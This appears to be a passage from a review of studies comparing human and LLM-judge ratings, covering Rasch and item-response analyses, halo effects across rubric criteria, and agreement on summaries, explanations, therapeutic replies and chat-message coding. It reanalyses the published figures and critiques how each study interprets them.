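In a study of hate speech, separate Rasch analyses of human and model ratings put the comments in nearly the same order, with a correlation of .916. Cong and colleagues used the same design on news summaries, and the two scales correlated at only .372. The hate-speech study had the advantage of comments that ranged from supportive to genocidal, while summaries of the same news article are probably much closer in quality. The hate-speech judges also included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whereas the largest model that rated the summaries had 14 billion parameters.

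### How much of the mismatch is random error

Sixteen summarisation systems each summarised the same 100 articles. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for relevance (coverage of the key points), consistency (agreement with the facts in the article), fluency (the quality of individual sentences) and coherence (how well the sentences work together). The 17 models received the article and the summary and rated one criterion per request, so a score on one criterion could not directly influence the next.

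Correcting the .372 for random error with the reported reliabilities gives .372/√(.859 × .948), or about .41. Cong and colleagues do not report this corrected figure, which is calculated here from their published ones. The correction assumes that the human raters' random errors are unrelated to the models' and that the two reliabilities reflect all of the random error and nothing else.

The second assumption is doubtful for the human ratings. The Rasch model treats one person's four scores for a summary as independent evidence, so it can count a rater's personal liking for a summary as quality, and the human reliability of .859 is probably too high. If the true reliability were .50, the corrected correlation would be .54. The correlation would reach 1 only if the human reliability were about .15, so random error alone is unlikely to explain the mismatch. Errors that the models share may inflate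 their reliability too, but this matters less for this comparison because shared errors are part of what the models collectively measure.

A bigger problem is that the eight people did not all measure the same thing. *SummEval* (2020), the paper that introduced these ratings, reports a correlation close to 0 between the average scores of the three experts and those of the five crowd workers. If the two groups' averages were equally spread out, a judge that reproduced the experts' averages exactly would correlate at only 3/√(3² + 5²), or about .51, with the average of all eight people.

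Cong and colleagues repeated the analysis with smaller panels. The values in the table are rank correlations, and the last column is for a second measure, the residual hardness of single criteria.

| Human raters | Models | Estimated quality | Residual hardness |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight | All 17 | .371 | .089 |
| All eight | The seven with at least 7 billion parameters | .408 | .039 |
| The three experts | The seven with at least 7 billion parameters | .688 | .092 |

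The correlation for quality hardly changed when the ten smallest models were dropped, but it rose from .408 to .688 without the crowd workers. The .408 therefore measures how well these models match a mixed group of people who disagreed among themselves, and it would be wrong to cite it as the general agreement between models and people. The reported reliabilities are for the full panels, so they can't be used to correct the .688 for unreliability, but any correction would raise it further. The experts are also the better reference here because they rated the summaries in two rounds, and their agreement after the second was .71.

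### Residual hardness

Two panels could agree on which summaries are good and still have trouble with different ones. To study this, Cong and colleagues measured how far the ratings of each summary on each criterion were from what the Rasch model expected. They call the average distance residual hardness:

$$H = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} |x_r - e_r|$$

$x_r$ is the rating from rater $r$, $e_r$ is the expected rating and $R$ is the number of raters in the panel. Suppose three teachers rate the spoon explanation for clarity. Their expected ratings under the Rasch model are 5, 6 and 7, but they give it 5, 8 and 4. The distances are 0, 2 and 3, so the residual hardness is 1.67.

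Now suppose the teachers give it 2, 3 and 4. Each rating is 3 points below expectation, so the residual hardness rises to 3, although the teachers agree completely once their severities are taken into account. They agree that the explanation is much less clear than its overall quality would suggest. Residual hardness therefore rises both when raters disagree and when they agree that a text is unusually weak or strong on one criterion. The balance between these two seems to differ between the panels. Residual hardness correlated with a weighted measure of local agreement at −.83 to −.87 for the human raters, but only at −.37 to −.62 for the models.

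Over the 6,400 combinations of summary and criterion, human and model hardness had a Pearson correlation of .145. The correlation was .283 when Cong and colleagues averaged the four criteria for each summary. Both correlations fell slightly when they removed raters with poor infit or outfit, and rose slightly when they fitted all the raters together.

The differences between criteria were clearer. Cong and colleagues called a rating task hard if its residual hardness was above the median for that panel.

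| Criterion | Hard for models | Hard for people |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 75% | 51% |
| Fluency | 49% | 49% |
| Relevance | 42% | 43% |
| Coherence | 35% | 57% |

They suggest that consistency is hard for models because it requires checking each claim against the article, while people may apply more varied standards to coherence. The gap for consistency grew from 23.9 to 26.2 percentage points when they compared the experts with the seven larger models.

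These percentages are relative because half of each panel's tasks count as hard by definition. If consistency is unusually hard for the models, other criteria must look easier, so the table can't show that coherence is easier for models than for people in absolute terms. Residual hardness also depends on where the ratings fall on the scale. When the expected rating is close to 5, most raters give a 5 and the distances are small, whereas an expected rating of 3 leaves room for larger distances. If models use the middle of the scale more for consistency, that alone would make consistency look harder for them.

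### Different constructs or different noise

The low correlation for hardness is weak evidence that people and models measure different constructs. If the Rasch model fitted both panels perfectly, all the residuals would be random. Hardness in one panel would then barely correlate with hardness in the other, even if both panels measured exactly the same quality. The correlation between the quality estimates is more direct evidence of whether the panels measure the same construct.

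Averages of eight or 17 distances are also noisy. If people and models found exactly the same cases hard, but the reliability of residual hardness was .30 for the people and .50 for the models, the expected correlation would be only .39. Cong and colleagues don't report these reliabilities, so the .145 can't be corrected as the .372 can. Splitting the human raters into two groups of four and correlating the groups' hardness values would be a useful check. If that correlation were also about .15, the models would differ from people no more than people differ from each other.

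But noise can't explain all the residuals, because random residuals would not produce large, stable differences between criteria. Cong and colleagues also trained a classifier to find cases that were easy for people but hard for models, using simple features of the articles and summaries, such as their words and lengths. Given one such case and one other case, it ranked them correctly 63 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The number of digits and negations in the summary helped it find these cases when the criterion was consistency. The classifier was less accurate on articles it had not seen in training, with an average precision of .289 compared with .233 for guessing, so most of the variation in individual cases remains unexplained.

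Cong and colleagues say that residual hardness may reflect disagreement, a poorly fitting Rasch model or structure that it leaves out, and that residual hardness need not mean the same thing for both panels. The signs of the residuals would help to distinguish these explanations. If most language models rated the same summaries lower for consistency than the Rasch model predicted, they would be treating consistency as a partly separate quality. Roughly equal numbers of positive and negative residuals would point to disagreement among the language models.

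### Treating prompt wordings as test items

Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, fitted a separate scale for each individual judge. They used the graded response model, which gives the probability of a score of at least $k$:

$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_p(\theta_j - b_{pk})}}$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of text $j$, $b_{pk}$ is the threshold for score $k$ under prompt wording $p$, and $a_p$ is that wording's discrimination. A text whose quality is one unit above the threshold for a score has a 73 percent chance of reaching that score when the discrimination is 1, and an 88 percent chance when it is 2.

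The prompt wordings take the place of test questions. For each judge, Choi and colleagues used the original prompt and three slightly altered versions, one with misspelled words, one with extra line breaks and one with five words replaced by synonyms. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all seven. The judges rated news summaries, dialogue replies, chatbot answers and AI-generated images.

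All four sets of scores come from the same judge, so $\theta_j$ represents how highly that judge tends to rate a text. If the judge consistently gave longer texts higher scores, $\theta_j$ would be stable but would mostly reflect length, although Choi and colleagues describe it as an intrinsic property of the text.

The first step checks whether each judge is consistent enough to compare with people. One requirement is a marginal reliability of at least .70, meaning that at least 70 percent of the variance in the quality estimates is not estimation error. Zhu's objection to reliability thresholds applies here too, because the result depends on the texts and the scale as well as on the judge. For the naturalness, coherence and engagingness of dialogue replies, changing from a three-point to a five-point scale raised reliabilities from between .57 and .87 to between .90 and .95.

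The other requirement concerns the variance of the quality estimates among texts with the same score. Choi and colleagues calculate this variance for each wording of the prompt and require the standard deviation of the variances to be no more than 10 percent of their mean. No judge met both requirements on every criterion, and none met this one on images, where this ratio ran from 16 to 132 percent. Choi and colleagues conclude that judging images is inherently more sensitive to the prompt.

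This measure is hard to interpret, however. If all four wordings produced equally random scores, the spread would be about the same for each, and the judge would look perfectly consistent. On the 11-point image scale, a judge can also look inconsistent when its scores change little. With 11 possible scores, texts or images that get the same score tend to be close in quality, so the average spread may be tiny and a small change in it can be a large percentage. In the same image tasks, McDonald's omega across the wordings was .79 to .99, which suggests that the scores changed much less than the percentages imply.

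### Calibration mismatch and validity gap

Choi and colleagues then compare the judges with people and distinguish two kinds of difference. In a calibration mismatch, the judge puts the cases in the same order as people but spaces them differently, as the compressing judge did earlier, so rescaling might correct the scores. In a validity gap, the judge orders the cases differently because its scores reflect something else, as with the reordering judge.

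Choi and colleagues' two summary statistics don't separate these cases. One is the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much one distribution would have to move to match another. It compares the distributions of quality estimates and ignores which text has which estimate, so shuffling a judge's estimates among the texts wouldn't change it. It also doesn't detect constant severity, because they set the average quality to 0 and the standard deviation to 1 in advance for each judge. A judge that took two points off every score would have higher thresholds but the same quality estimates.

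The other statistic is the judge's gap in estimated quality between the highest- and lowest-scoring texts or images, divided by the same gap for human raters. This ratio was above 1 in nearly every comparison, reaching 3.19 for text and 4.40 for images. Choi and colleagues interpret this as judges perceiving a wider range of quality than people do. Noisier human ratings could also raise the ratio, because the graded response model pulls uncertain estimates towards the average. With a reliability of .90 for the judge and .50 for the people, this alone would make the judge's estimates about 1.34 times as spread out as the human ones.

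Their main evidence for the distinction comes from charts showing a judge's median quality estimate at each human score. On the text tasks, the medians rose with the human scores, and Choi and colleagues conclude that the judges measure the same construct as people but on a different scale. On the image tasks, the medians often levelled off or fell, which they call a validity gap.

Rising medians are too weak a test for the first conclusion. Suppose a judge's scores correlate with human scores at .30, and both are normally distributed. The judge's median score would be 0.6 standard deviations higher for texts one standard deviation above the human average than for texts one standard deviation below it, so the chart would show a clear upward trend. But if we took one text from each group, the judge would give the higher score to the text that humans rated lower about a third of the time.

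Choi and colleagues summarise the correlations for text as moderate, at .2 to .5, but their full results vary more widely. The averages below are simple means of the published values.

| Task | Criteria | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 4 | .40 | .75 | .55 |
| Dialogue replies | 5 | .21 | .54 | .37 |
| Chatbot answers | 5 | −.03 | .49 | .34 |
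| AI-generated images | 6 | −.25 | .22 | .01 |

If the judges and human raters differed only in calibration, they would rank the texts in the same order, and only random error and coarse or uneven scales should keep the correlation below 1. Suppose the judges' reliability for the chatbot answers was .80. Random error could then explain the whole shortfall only if the human reliability were about .14. Human ratings are sometimes that unreliable, but Choi and colleagues would need to show that these were. Without that evidence, correlations of .2 to .5 are better described as partial overlap with the human construct.

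The claim is most convincing for the consistency of news summaries, where the seven judges' correlations were .55 to .75. This criterion was unusually hard for the small models that Cong and colleagues tested, but larger models may not share that difficulty. The reliability estimates also call for caution, because Gemini 2.5 Flash had a correlation of .75 with people on consistency but a marginal reliability of .55. Correcting for that reliability alone would give an impossible correlation of 1.01, so .55 is probably too low for this purpose.

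The image results could indicate a validity gap, since the judges had reliabilities of .80 to .96 but their scores had almost no correlation with human ratings. However, very noisy human ratings would also produce correlations this low. Because the correlations were so close to 0 for all seven judges, it would also be worth checking that the human and model scores referred to the same images.

Contradictions in the prompts may have added to the differences in spacing. As printed in the paper's appendix, the prompt for news summaries describes a scale from 1 to 3 and then asks for scores from 1 to 5. The prompt for dialogue replies does the reverse for three of its criteria.

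### Agreement within and between the two groups

A correlation between human and model ratings is easier to interpret alongside the correlations among the people and among the models. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) reports all three for answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five models, including Grok 4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same 1,182 answers.

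If the raters in a group share a construct and make independent errors, the average correlation between pairs of them estimates the reliability of a single rater. The last column shows the correlation between a judge and a person, corrected for unreliability using these estimates. Like the .41, the corrected values are new calculations from published results.

| Criterion | Two judges | Two people | One judge and one person | Corrected |
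|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | .356 | .357 | .207 | .58 |
| Hallucinations | .349 | .364 | .239 | .67 |
| Task quality | .530 | .474 | .418 | .83 |

On linguistic acceptability, the model judges agreed with each other as much as the human raters did, but they agreed much less with the humans. The models therefore had something in common that the humans did not share. The models matched the humans more closely on task quality, which covers requirements that a rater can check. Mukherjee and colleagues treat this as a general difference between objective and subjective criteria, though they had only one objective criterion.

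These corrected values are more trustworthy than the .41 for news summaries because the reliabilities come from agreement between different raters. One rater's general impression of an answer can't inflate the reliabilities unless other raters share it. The corrected values still estimate only the match between these three annotators and these five models, and another group of people might share a different view of acceptability.

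Mukherjee and colleagues express the results as angles, where 90 degrees means no correlation, and emphasise that the judges' average never reached the human level on the two subjective criteria. The shortfall looks small when expressed as correlations. The average of all five judges correlated with the average of two people at about .38 for linguistic acceptability and .41 for hallucinations, compared with about .43 and .44 for a third person.

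### Rubric criteria that collapse into one factor

Judges can also differ from people in how their scores on separate criteria relate. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, studied this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests. The four judges were GPT-4o mini, GPT-3.5 Turbo, QwQ-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Each judge compared each model's answer with one from a fixed baseline model. In a single response, the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict.

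In Feuer and colleagues' first setting, the rank correlations between most pairs of criteria were above .93 on average. They call this factor collapse and conclude that the judges can't meaningfully tell the criteria apart. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites the study, along with other evidence of halo-related effects in LLM judges, as a reason to have a judge score each criterion separately.

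However, correlations this high are not halo if the answers' true quality on the criteria is that strongly correlated. The answers came from models ranging from OPT-125M, a very small model from 2022, to GPT-4, and an answer from OPT-125M is likely to be worse than one from GPT-4 on almost every criterion. Suppose general quality has a variance of 9 across the answers and each criterion has its own separate variance of 1. A perfect judge's ratings on two criteria would then correlate at 9/10, or .90. If the answers came from similar models and general quality had a variance of only 1, the correlation would be .50.

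The rubric itself adds some overlap. It states under both correctness and conciseness that short answers typically score higher, so a judge that follows it will give related scores on the two criteria.

Feuer and colleagues had no human ratings of the same answers, so they could not show how strongly the criteria should correlate. Trained human raters' scores on different traits also correlate. On the English essays that Sunkavalli analysed, the raw correlations between traits were .54 to .74 for the human raters, and on the Portuguese essays they were .48 to .79 for the judges. Sunkavalli attributes such correlations mainly to real differences in writing ability. The correlation of .93 is higher than any of these, which is a reason to suspect some halo, but essays by school students probably vary less in quality than answers from OPT-125M and GPT-4.

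Feuer and colleagues also asked judges to rate correctness, conciseness and style in separate requests. The scores changed a lot, but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that scoring everything in one response did not cause the problem. The result also makes the kind of halo in which a judge's first score influences the later ones less likely. A judge could still form the same general impression in every request, or the better models could really be better on all three criteria.

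Another result from Feuer and colleagues is hard to reconcile with a simple halo effect, in which one impression determines all of a judge's scores. If that were happening, the criterion scores should predict the judge's overall verdict well. They explained 74 percent of the variance in GPT-4o mini's verdicts, but only about 10 to 13 percent in DeepSeek-R1's when it did not reason first. Feuer and colleagues conclude that such judges don't follow their own rubric.

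For DeepSeek-R1, missing data may be part of the reason. In the settings where the model did not reason first, the scoring software could not extract 13 to 21 percent of its ratings and recorded them as "no preference". If a failed response becomes a tie on all five criteria, it can make the criteria look more closely related than they are. This can't explain GPT-4o mini's results, since the software failed on only 0.06 percent of its ratings.

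Mukherjee and colleagues provide part of the missing human comparison with a second dataset, in which people and 14 base models rated the same answers to health questions for clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. The researchers needed four independent components to account for 95 percent of the variance in people's four scores, but three or fewer for 11 of the 14 models.

This is consistent with judges merging criteria more than people do, but random error can produce the same result. Suppose a person forms only one general impression of each answer, and random error reduces the correlations between the four scores to .50. The main component then accounts for 62.5 percent of the variance and the other three for 12.5 percent each, so all four are needed to reach 95 percent. For a more consistent judge with the same single impression and correlations of .93, two components would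 be enough. The number of components was also almost unrelated to how well a judge agreed with people (a correlation of .12 across 40 judges).

A fair test of halo on Arena-Hard Auto would have several people rate a sample of the same answers on the same five criteria. Having several raters would let researchers check whether the differences between a person's correctness and style scores are reproducible or just noise. They could then test whether the judges' scores differ between criteria in the same way. Comparing answers from models of similar ability would make the test more sensitive, because large differences in general quality would no longer dominate the correlations.

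## Studies of explanations and behaviour scored by both people and models

The studies of summaries and everyday answers found that agreement between people and model judges varied with the criterion. It can vary more for explanations and behaviour, because some of their traits are almost countable, such as whether an explanation contains an analogy, while others depend on interpretation, such as whether a reply shows empathy. Some studies compare people and models only on average scores, where agreement can be very different from agreement on single cases.

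### Teachers' analyses of classroom video

Yang, Wang and Zhai (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Assess Teachers' Pedagogical Content Knowledge*, analysed written explanations by 187 science teachers. Each teacher watched three classroom videos and wrote first about the students' ideas in each video, then about how the teacher in it responded to them. Three trained people, GPT-4 and an older machine-learning scorer scored every answer 1 or 0. GPT-4 had the rubric and three scored examples for each task, while the older scorer was trained on human scores.

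The researchers fitted a many-facet Rasch model to each task. They label the rater values "severity" in their table, but a higher value means a more lenient rater.

| Rater | Students' ideas (logits) | Teacher's response (logits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.93 | +5.19 |
| Three human raters | −0.28 to −0.23 | −1.27 to −0.69 |
| Older machine-learning scorer | −0.37 | −1.60 |

GPT-4 was the most lenient rater on both tasks, about 1.2 logits more lenient than the average human rater on the first and 6.1 on the second. An answer with a 10 percent chance of getting a 1 from the average human rater would have a 26 percent chance with GPT-4 on the first task and a 98 percent chance on the second. The older scorer was the strictest rater, but only 0.1 to 0.3 logits stricter than the strictest human.

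The variance between raters rose from 0.25 on the first task to 6.34 on the second, and GPT-4 accounts for nearly all of the increase. Among the other four raters, the variance of the estimates was below 0.01 on the first task and about 0.2 on the second. Yang and colleagues think the second task probably requires more interpretation, which makes raters diverge. But GPT-4 had only one prompt per task, so it's hard to tell whether the interpretive trait or the wording of the second prompt caused the increase.

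At 6 logits of extra leniency, GPT-4 probably passed most of the answers on the second task, though the paper reports neither its pass rate nor its agreement with the human raters. If a judge passes nearly everyone, its ratings reveal little about who understands teaching better, and adjusting for leniency can't add that information. The Rasch model also gave each teacher one standing per task across all five raters, which assumes that the raters measured the same construct. Infit and outfit values for each rater would have partly tested this assumption, but the researchers did not report any.

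### Explanatory analogies

In *From Geometry to Behavior*, Xu (2026) studied how to make language models explain things by analogy. Qwen 2.5 72B scored the quality of the analogies from 1 to 5. To validate this judge, Xu had 15 people score 90 explanations with the same rubric. Three models had each explained some of the 30 concepts under three conditions: a neutral prompt, a request for an analogy, and a neutral prompt while Xu adjusted the model's internal activations to encourage analogies.

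The judge's scores had a rank correlation of .663 with the average human scores (95 percent interval .534 to .763). The human scores correlated about half as strongly with the judge's scores for fluency and for following instructions. Xu concludes that people and the judge measure the same construct.

The three kinds of explanation differ greatly, which is a problem. The judge's averages below cover the same three models but all 300 of Xu's test concepts.

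| Explanation | Average human score | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral prompt | 1.32 | 2.73 |
| Neutral prompt with adjusted activations | 3.16 | 3.34 |
| Request for an analogy | 3.80 | 4.07 |

A judge might recognise these three kinds of explanation but be unable to tell which of two analogies was better. It would then give every explanation of the same kind the same score. If the human scores had a standard deviation of 1 point within each kind, this judge's scores would have a Pearson correlation of about .72 with them. A correlation of .663 over all 90 explanations is therefore compatible with no agreement about the quality of the analogies within each kind.

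Random error in the human scores can't account for much of the shortfall from 1. The raters' Krippendorff's alpha was .637, and by the standard formula the average of 15 such raters has a reliability of about .96. The rest could come from random error in the judge's scores, its coarse five-point scale, or a difference between the judge's and the raters' criteria for a good analogy.

The correlation does support a more modest use of the judge, which can tell explanations with analogies from those without and ranks the three kinds in the same order as people do. But the judge seems to compress the differences. Adjusting the activations raised the human scores by 1.84 points and the judge's by only 0.61, so anyone relying on the judge would underestimate how much the technique changed the explanations. Correlations calculated separately within each kind would better test whether the judge and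 people measure the same construct.

### Whether a justification helps readers spot errors

In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) studied the justifications that language models give for their answers. A good justification should help a reader accept correct answers and reject wrong ones. The researchers wanted to use LLM judges in place of human readers, so they compared three small models, including GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, with 19 undergraduates on 40 answers to competition mathematics problems. The models and students judged whether an answer was correct, sometimes with the justification and sometimes without it.

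| What the rater saw | How the models judged | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of models | Kappa between people and models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | Immediately | .836 | .550 | .065 |
| Answer only | After reasoning | .836 | .850 | .481 |
| Answer and justification | Immediately | .809 | .848 | .501 |
| Answer and justification | After reasoning | .809 | .908 | .488 |

The models' accuracy without justifications was .550 largely because Zhu and colleagues chose the 40 answers so that the models' immediate verdicts would be right on half of them. When items are picked partly because a rater got them wrong, almost any change in procedure tends to improve accuracy, so the rise from .550 to .848 exaggerates how much the justifications helped. The students' accuracy fell by .027, but each figure is based on about 150 judgments, so the difference has a standard error of about .04 and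 could easily be chance.

Most of the agreement between people and models arises because both usually found the correct verdict. Two raters who are each right more than 80 percent of the time will agree often even if their mistakes are unrelated. With unrelated mistakes, and equal accuracy on right and wrong answers, the kappas in the second and third rows would be about .47 and .43, whereas the observed values are .481 and .501. To replace readers, the models would also need to be misled by the same justifications, and kappas near .50 provide little evidence that they are.

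This matters because the paper's main findings come from LLM judges alone. More accurate models tended to write justifications that made wrong answers harder for the judges to catch. In one case, judges were given justifications for wrong answers that they had accepted without one. They caught 72 percent of these errors when the justifications came from an 8-billion-parameter Tulu model before preference training, and 60 percent when they came from the same model after it. The human check covered only mathematics of intermediate difficulty, but the findings also cover factual questions.

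### Single responses and averages

In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, people and language-model judges rated the behaviour of language models. The 300 responses that both groups rated came from 25 models, an average of 12 per model, and each had about three human ratings. The judges were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and none of them rated models from its own company.

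Raters scored each response on five traits: guardedness (caution and readiness to refuse), verbosity (unrequested elaboration), responsiveness (adapting to the user), boldness (being original and opinionated), and deference (keeping to the request and withholding judgment). On single responses, the correlation between people and judges ranged from .14 for deference to .60 for guardedness. The first three columns below show the study's intraclass correlations for all five traits, and the last column shows ordinary correlations between people's and judges' averages for each model.

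| Trait | People with each other | Judges with each other | People with judges, single responses | People with judges, model averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guardedness | .43 | .82 | .51 | .78 |
| Verbosity | .42 | .61 | .45 | .53 |
| Responsiveness | .18 | .49 | .42 | .62 |
| Boldness | .25 | .43 | .16 | .57 |
| Deference | .20 | .31 | .12 | .38 |

Averaging ratings across a model's responses removes much of the variation specific to each response, whether it comes from random error or a real disagreement. Suppose ratings of guardedness have a variance of 1, of which 0.2 reflects how guarded each model is in general. Suppose also that people and the judge agree perfectly about the models' general tendencies, but their views on which of a model's responses are more guarded than the rest are unrelated. Their ratings of single responses would correlate at .20. Averaging 12 responses per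 model would shrink the remaining variance from 0.8 to 0.067 and raise the correlation to 0.2/0.267, or .75.

Such a judge would be useful for ranking models, at least on similar prompts, but useless for finding one model's overcautious replies. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of .14 means that people and judges would put two randomly chosen responses in the same order only about 54 percent of the time. At .60, the figure is about 70 percent. Agreement may be even lower on typical responses, because the researcher chose the 300 to cover the full range of the judges' scores, which tends to raise correlations.

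Averages can also agree for reasons that people would not endorse. The 25 models had answered questionnaires about their own behaviour. On responsiveness, these self-descriptions correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with the human ratings, and correcting for the unreliability of the human averages raises the latter only to .26. The judges' ratings may partly reflect the same idea of a helpful assistant as the models' self-descriptions, but the evidence is weak. The difference between the two correlations had a p-value of .042, which was not corrected for testing several traits.

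### Therapeutic replies

Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?*, compared four language-model judges (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini) with three experts who had psychiatric training. The study used 1,000 requests for mental health support, each with one human reply and replies from nine language models. The judges and experts scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven qualities, four of which the researchers call cognitive and three affective (emotional).

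Before calculating their intraclass correlations, they averaged each model's scores over all 1,000 conversations, so each coefficient rests on nine or so averages. They also published the mean squared error between judge and human scores on single replies. Together with the average difference $d$ and the two standard deviations, it determines the correlation on single replies:

$$r = \frac{d^2 + s_h^2 + s_m^2 - \text{MSE}}{2\,s_h\,s_m}$$

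The last column of the table gives this correlation averaged over the four judges. The ICCs use the consistency form, which ignores differences in rater severity.

| Quality | Type | Average human score | Judge minus human | ICC on model averages | Correlation on single replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | Cognitive | 3.7 | +0.25 to +0.77 | .85–.95 | .57 |
| Informativeness | Cognitive | 4.0 | −0.14 to +0.46 | .86–.92 | .59 |
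| Relevance | Cognitive | 4.5 | +0.05 to +0.43 | .31–.73 | .39 |
| Safety | Cognitive | 4.7 | +0.12 to +0.25 | .26–.69 | .42 |
| Empathy | Affective | 4.0 | +0.58 to +0.82 | .84–.91 | .49 |
| Helpfulness | Affective | 3.9 | +0.43 to +0.75 | .73–.90 | .57 |
| Understanding | Affective | 4.5 | +0.03 to +0.40 | .36–.87 | .40 |

The highest ICC in the study, .95, was for o4-mini's guidance scores. Badawi and colleagues treat a high ICC with a narrow interval as a sign that a judge is suitable for clinical use. But on single replies, o4-mini's scores correlated with the experts' at only .61. Even after subtracting its average leniency, its typical error would be 0.96 points, compared with 1.08 for giving every reply the average human score. A clinic that screens replies before patients see them needs accuracy on single replies, which the ICC of .95 doesn't measure.

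The split between cognitive and affective qualities explains little of the ranking of replies. The judges' scores tracked the experts' equally well on helpfulness and guidance, and somewhat less well on empathy. The match was weakest on relevance, safety and understanding, the three qualities with human averages of 4.5 or more. When nearly every reply gets a 4 or a 5, there is little variation for a judge to reproduce. This is a simpler explanation than the researchers' suggestion that safety and relevance may need expertise that LLMs lack. The high safety scores also mean that the data contain few unsafe replies, too few to establish how well a judge would recognise one.

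Severity fits the split better. All four judges overrated empathy by more than half a point, and three overrated it more than any other quality.

### Coding messages from different groups

A judge that works well on average may work less well for some writers. Hao, Cui and colleagues tested this in *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT* (2025; journal version *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using LLM*, 2026) with 8,479 chat messages from online teams of four. The teams solved a letter-and-number puzzle, chose an apartment or negotiated the plan for a fundraising event. Two trained people and GPT-4o assigned each message to one of five categories, such as sharing information or acknowledging a partner's input.

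The researchers modelled the odds that GPT-4o would agree with the more expert of the two human coders, accounting for each person and team contributing many messages. They compare the method to tests for differential item functioning. The message writer's gender made no significant difference to the odds of agreement. Across all tasks, the kappa between GPT-4o and the expert was .654 for men's messages and .685 for women's, almost the same as between the two human coders (.647 and .679).

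Race made no significant difference overall, but the negotiation task was less even.

| Participants | Messages | Kappa, two people | Kappa, GPT-4o and expert | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,795 | .488 | .605 | +.118 |
| Black | 253 | .466 | .435 | −.031 |
| Hispanic | 106 | .405 | .572 | +.167 |
| Asian | 176 | .634 | .476 | −.158 |

GPT-4o's agreement with the expert fell more from the puzzle to the negotiation for Black participants than for White participants (p = .018). Hao and colleagues argue that this is not a bias against Black participants, because GPT-4o matched the expert on Black participants' messages about as well as the second human coder did, and was unusually accurate on White participants' messages. That describes the numbers fairly, but if the codes counted towards a score, White participants' codes would still be closer to the expert's.

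For Asian participants, GPT-4o agreed with the expert significantly less than the second person did (p = .020). The researchers attribute this to limited statistical power, which is puzzling because low power makes differences harder to detect. Chance is a better explanation, since they made 12 such comparisons by race and task, and with no real differences the probability of at least one p-value below .05 would be nearly one half.

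Equal agreement across groups would not show that the codes mean the same thing in each group. GPT-4o could make as many mistakes for one group as for another, but label the first group's messages as sharing information too often and the second group's too rarely. The researchers say they had too few messages from the smaller groups to compare the categories.

### Do visible traits transfer better?

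Several of these results suggest that judges match people better on concrete traits than on traits that require inference. GPT-4 was even more lenient when teachers' answers concerned how someone responded to students. People and judges agreed most about guardedness, which shows in refusals and warnings, and least about deference. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument* calls this pattern a "concreteness gradient" but uses the term only to describe the ordering.

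Low agreement among people could produce the same pattern, because no judge can agree closely with inconsistent ratings. Correcting the single-response correlations for the unreliability of both groups gives about .95 for guardedness and .41 for deference. (This treats the panel as three judges throughout, although some responses had only two.) Unreliability in the two groups therefore explains almost all of the shortfall for guardedness but only part of it for deference. With 300 responses, the corrected value for deference could plausibly be anywhere from .1 to .7, but it would reach 1 only if human reliability were about .03 instead of .20.

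The model averages are less decisive. Correcting them for human unreliability alone gives .99 for guardedness, .95 for verbosity, .90 for responsiveness, .81 for boldness and .68 for deference. This order still fits the hypothesis, but the differences between the values are very uncertain because there are only 25 models.

Responsiveness fits neither explanation well. It is a broad, evaluative trait, and people agreed about it less than about any other, yet on single responses the judges matched people much better on responsiveness than on boldness. In the communication study, human disagreement seems to explain the whole difference between tasks. GPT-4o's kappa with the expert fell from about .73 on the puzzle to between .57 and .60 on the negotiation, but the kappa between the two people fell further, from about .74 to about .51. We can't yet tell whether human disagreement explains the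 results for the therapeutic replies, because the researchers did not report how well the three experts agreed with each other.

Even when a trait is as visible as verbosity, judges and people may not be rating the same thing. The judges' average verbosity ratings of the 25 models correlated at .87 with the number of words per response, compared with .44 for the human ratings. The study concludes that judges, unlike people, treat verbosity as almost the same thing as length. However, the human averages had a reliability of only .31, and correcting for this raises their correlation with length from .44 to .79, so people may rely on length almost as much as the judges do.

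A proper test of the hypothesis would need people to rate how concrete each trait is before anyone sees the agreement figures. It would also need cases that vary equally on every trait, and enough human ratings of each case to measure human reliability well. The therapeutic replies show why equal variation matters. Relevance sounds more concrete than empathy, but it varied less and had lower agreement.

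The methods of these six studies also limit their conclusions, because none tested measurement invariance between human and model ratings. Yang and colleagues used a Rasch model, and Hao and colleagues borrowed the logic of differential item functioning. The studies of analogies, justifications, model behaviour and therapeutic replies compared human and model ratings using correlations, kappas and intraclass correlations, and sometimes average differences. The two-source factor model would suit the data on therapeutic replies, since people and models both scored the same seven qualities.

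A Rasch model of the judges' ratings would not have shown whether they measured the right construct either. In *Using large language models to evaluate ethical persuasion text*, Barney, Wind and Krishna (2026) fitted one to ratings by GPT-3.5 and two other older models, with no human raters. The models rated how ethically 503 texts, most of them written by GPT-4, tried to persuade. After the researchers removed badly fitting texts and prompts and merged ten score categories into four, the average fit was close to ideal. But one of their sample prompts tells the model to give a higher score the more often a text uses words such as "we" and "our". A model could follow that instruction consistently and fit well without measuring ethical persuasion.

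## Correcting, monitoring and deciding when a model may replace a human rater

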